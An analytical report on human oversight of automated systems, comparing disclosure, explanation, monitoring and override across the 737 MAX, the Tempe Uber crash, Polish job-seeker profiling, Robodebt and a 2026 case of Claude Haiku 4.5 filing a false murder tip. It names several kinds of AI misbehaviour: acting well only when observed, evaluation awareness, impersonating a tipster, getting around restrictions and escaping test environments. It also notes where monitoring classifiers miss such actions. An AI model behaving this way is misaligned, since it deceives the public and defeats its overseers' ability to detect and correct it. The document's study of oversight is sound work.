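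A system that behaves well only when observed undermines the evidence that monitoring provides. If staff check 10,000 of the housing agent's actions and find no misconduct, they can normally conclude with 95 per cent confidence that misconduct occurs in fewer than about 3 actions in 10,000. But if the agent can tell which actions they will check, it might misbehave in 1 per cent of the others, more than 30 times that limit.

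Developers already have to allow for models that recognise tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, which reports that the model showed "many clear examples of verbalized evaluation awareness" in staged scenarios about blackmail and other crimes. Anthropic did not publish the full results because it wasn't confident that they represented the model's behaviour in real situations. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model would behave worse elsewhere. The model's remarks helped Anthropic notice the problem, so monitoring is rated "helped". A model that hid its awareness could also give a misleading explanation, so explanation is rated "untouched".

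Override does not help when the overseer is inattentive, because she is the person who would have to use it. Monitoring can help if it covers her work as well as the agent's, for example by planting errors to see whether she catches them.

When a deployer wants the harmful result, how well each goal guards against it depends on who receives the information and who has the power to stop the system. Notices and explanations reach people outside the organisation, who can complain, publish or sue. Internal monitoring reports the harm only to the deployer, who intended it. Monitoring and override would both be more effective if a regulator did the monitoring and could stop the system.

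### The Boeing 737 MAX

Three of the five real systems discussed here were fairly simple automation that few people would call AI. They still belong in the comparison, because people had to oversee them in similar ways.

According to the EDPS, Boeing assumed that MCAS, the system that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, would handle a well-defined task while pilots dealt with anything that needed judgement. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS before the first crash, in October 2018. The system also relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. The crew had to work out what was happening while trying to counteract the system.

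The pilots had a means of override, a pair of switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used. Indonesian investigators found that a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, used the switches and landed safely. Disclosure, explanation and monitoring had all failed on both flights, and only one crew found the right response in time. Telling pilots about MCAS and training them to recognise its failures might well have prevented the first crash.

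The second crash, in March 2019, shows that disclosure isn't enough when the override is too weak for the situation. By then Boeing and the US regulator had reminded pilots of the procedure with the switches, so the crew knew more than the first crew did. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the switches but then couldn't adjust the aircraft's trim by hand.

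Boeing eventually changed the system as well as the training. The new version of MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event and can't push the nose down so far that pilots are unable to pull it up. These changes strengthened the pilots' override and made them less likely to need it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faulted both her distraction and Uber's inadequate arrangements for ensuring that she was supervising the car.

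The driver had a working brake and steering wheel, so the override itself was sound. She also knew the car was automated. Monitoring failed in two places. The driver wasn't watching the road, and the car's observations never reached her. The NTSB found that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the car to warn the driver, and had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking.

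The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. A second person in the car, or a camera that detected inattention, might therefore have changed the outcome. Emergency braking was the more dependable remedy because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. Disclosure and explanation have almost no bearing on this case. The pedestrian was an affected person, but a notice on the car saying it drove itself would hardly have protected her as she crossed a dark road.

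Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "handover", in which a person takes over when a system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Handover requires the person to already know what is happening. The EDPS quotes the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who writes that such last-minute transfers of control worsen human performance.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little power to prevent a failure can take the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

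Suppose an officer has to approve 300 of the housing agent's refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. She has 90 seconds for each, which is too little time to read a lease and recalculate an entitlement. When a newspaper reports that the agent has wrongly refused hundreds of families, the city replies that a trained officer approved every case. This is true, but it directs the blame at the officer, who had the least say in how the process worked. Gaube and colleagues warn of such arrangements, which give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

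The legal aftermath in Tempe looks like an example. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

But the driver had some control, and the idea of a crumple zone could become an excuse for real carelessness. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a careful, properly trained person in the same position. Such a person might well have braked in Tempe, so the driver deserves some of the blame, although research on vigilance suggests that many people would eventually have stopped paying attention. A careful officer with 90 seconds per case would have approved most of the same refusals, so the city has built a crumple zone, whether or not anyone intended it.

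None of the four goals guarantees that the right person takes the blame. A city can make this worse by giving an officer the power to override only on paper, because that formal power makes her look responsible. Monitoring can protect her if it records how much time she had and whether managers acted on her warnings.

### Poland's profiling of job seekers

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category affected how much help they received. The EDPS reports that advisers were supposed to supervise the algorithm and had the authority to change its classifications. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

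Official figures showed that advisers changed the category in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They would also have made few changes if the algorithm had been accurate, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that oversight failed. It is much more concerning given the evidence that some advisers were not free to disagree. Having people who were free to disagree reclassify a random sample of cases could have shown how many classifications were wrong.

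The scheme met the goal of override on paper, but in some offices advisers couldn't change the algorithm's results. It also didn't fully meet the goal of explanation, because advisers received the results in a form that made it hard to judge whether they suited a particular person. Better explanations would have helped advisers who were free to act on them, but where a manager had banned changes, they would only have made advisers more aware of errors they couldn't correct.

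More time, clear criteria and protection from reprisals might have corrected many individual decisions, but they would not have settled whether the state should ration help in this way. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the profiling ended the following year.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income benefit recipients had reported with their tax records, and demanded repayment when the two didn't seem to match. It miscalculated many of these debts because it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year.

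Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and truthfully reported no income. The scheme would spread her earnings over 26 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each, and treat her as having concealed 13,000 dollars while on benefits.

Staff in Australia were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many sent them out without a proper review. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override the system in theory, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The officers in Poland lacked time and permission, whereas in Australia these targets were the more important obstacle.

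The scheme also failed at explanation. A recipient who learned how it had calculated her debt could have seen the mistake, because she knew which months she had worked. Instead, many people had to find old payslips to disprove debts whose basis they didn't understand.

More internal monitoring might have changed little. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt found the scheme neither fair nor legal. It reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts based on averaging might be unlawful, but the scheme went ahead anyway. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a deployer wanting the harmful result, although the government wanted the savings and not unlawful debts as such. An outside power finally made the difference when one recipient challenged her debt in court and the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt had no valid basis.

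### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the model posed as someone with knowledge of the killing.

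The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

The case combines impersonation with a rare harmful action. The police received no notice that an AI system had written the tip, so disclosure failed when it would have been most useful. Anthropic later disclosed the incident to the police and the public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases in which models submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on outside servers or got around restrictions on data and tools, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The tip had minimal impact only because a spam mark, over which Anthropic had no control, kept it from the police.

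Monitoring caught most of the cases, but much too late. Anthropic had kept records of what its models did, but the transcript review that found these cases only began in July. With a faster search, the police would have known sooner, but the model would still have pressed "submit". Override could not help either, because nobody was in a position to stop the model before it sent the form.

Anthropic gave only a general explanation. According to Fortune, the company attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude gets around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This doesn't obviously fit a model that had to invent its own tasks and chose to fill in a police form. A better explanation of that choice could help Anthropic change the model's training, but it would not have helped the police in July.

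The classifier that Anthropic built to detect escapes from test environments might not have caught the tip either, because it flags unexpected internet access and this task apparently required the model to use real websites. A monitor that held every form until someone approved it would probably have stopped the tip, but it would also have slowed the tests. Giving the model copies of websites would have been even safer, because a false tip sent to a copy reaches nobody. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring measures work.

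### Real failures are combined

Each of the five failures involved more than one goal, so critics could reasonably object that separating the goals is misleading. In an aircraft, for example, pilots can't override a system without knowing what it is doing, and they can't learn this from a manual that doesn't mention the system. A manager who used the table might fix one missing part and report that the problem was solved without preventing the next crash.

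Multiplying coverage, detection and remediation rates, as Manheim and Homewood do, shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose officers look at half of all wrongful refusals, recognise 20 per cent of these and correct 20 per cent of those they recognise. They then correct 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of all wrongful refusals. Perfect correction alone would raise this to only 10 per cent, and adding perfect detection would raise it to 50 per cent.

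The parts of an oversight system also affect one another. Automatic braking may make a driver less attentive, and an explanation that helps an officer understand a decision may also make her too willing to accept it. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that systems combining people and machines can "foster the worst of both worlds", for example when a person slows down a fast algorithm and their bias makes it less consistent. An organisation therefore can't predict the combined effect of several safeguards by adding up their separate benefits.

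Even a combined failure has specific missing parts, and these differ from case to case. In Tempe, the driver had the power to stop the car but wasn't watching. Some Polish advisers could recognise a bad classification but were not allowed to change it. Australian officials had the power to stop Robodebt and had heard the legal warnings, but were unwilling to act. An investigator could describe all three as "inadequate human oversight" without learning what to do next. For example, a camera that detects inattention might have saved a life in Tempe but would not have helped stop Robodebt.

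The objection is right that an organisation should test its safeguards together, with the people who will use them, because the table can't show how they will interact. But the organisation still has to know what each safeguard was supposed to do to design that test or interpret a bad result.

### Failures that no oversight goal addresses

Some systems are too unreliable for any overseer to make safe. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many oncologists had neither the time nor the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. Relying on doctors to catch errors can also discourage a company from testing its product properly. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system because it can't deal with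 every risk.

A harmful rule can also remain in force even when all four goals are met. Suppose the city council sets an income limit so low that families who earn too much to qualify still can't pay their rent. The housing agent applies the limit correctly. Claimants know about the agent and receive faithful explanations, staff confirm that its error rate is zero, and officers have no legal grounds to override it. The remedy is to change the limit, which is up to the council and its voters.

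Other harms are invisible to any single deployer. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 2 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, almost nobody is wrongly refused by all ten. But if they all buy the same scoring model and use the same records, the same 2 per cent may be unable to borrow anywhere. Each lender's monitoring would show the same error rate in both situations. A regulator could find the difference by comparing the lenders' refusals, but only with data from all of them.

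Limiting what a system can do is often the most reliable protection against rare dangerous actions and fast irreversible harm. A housing agent that can't send money to a new bank account doesn't need an officer who can stop it within two seconds. The drawback is that some claimants really do change banks and will have to wait for a clerk.
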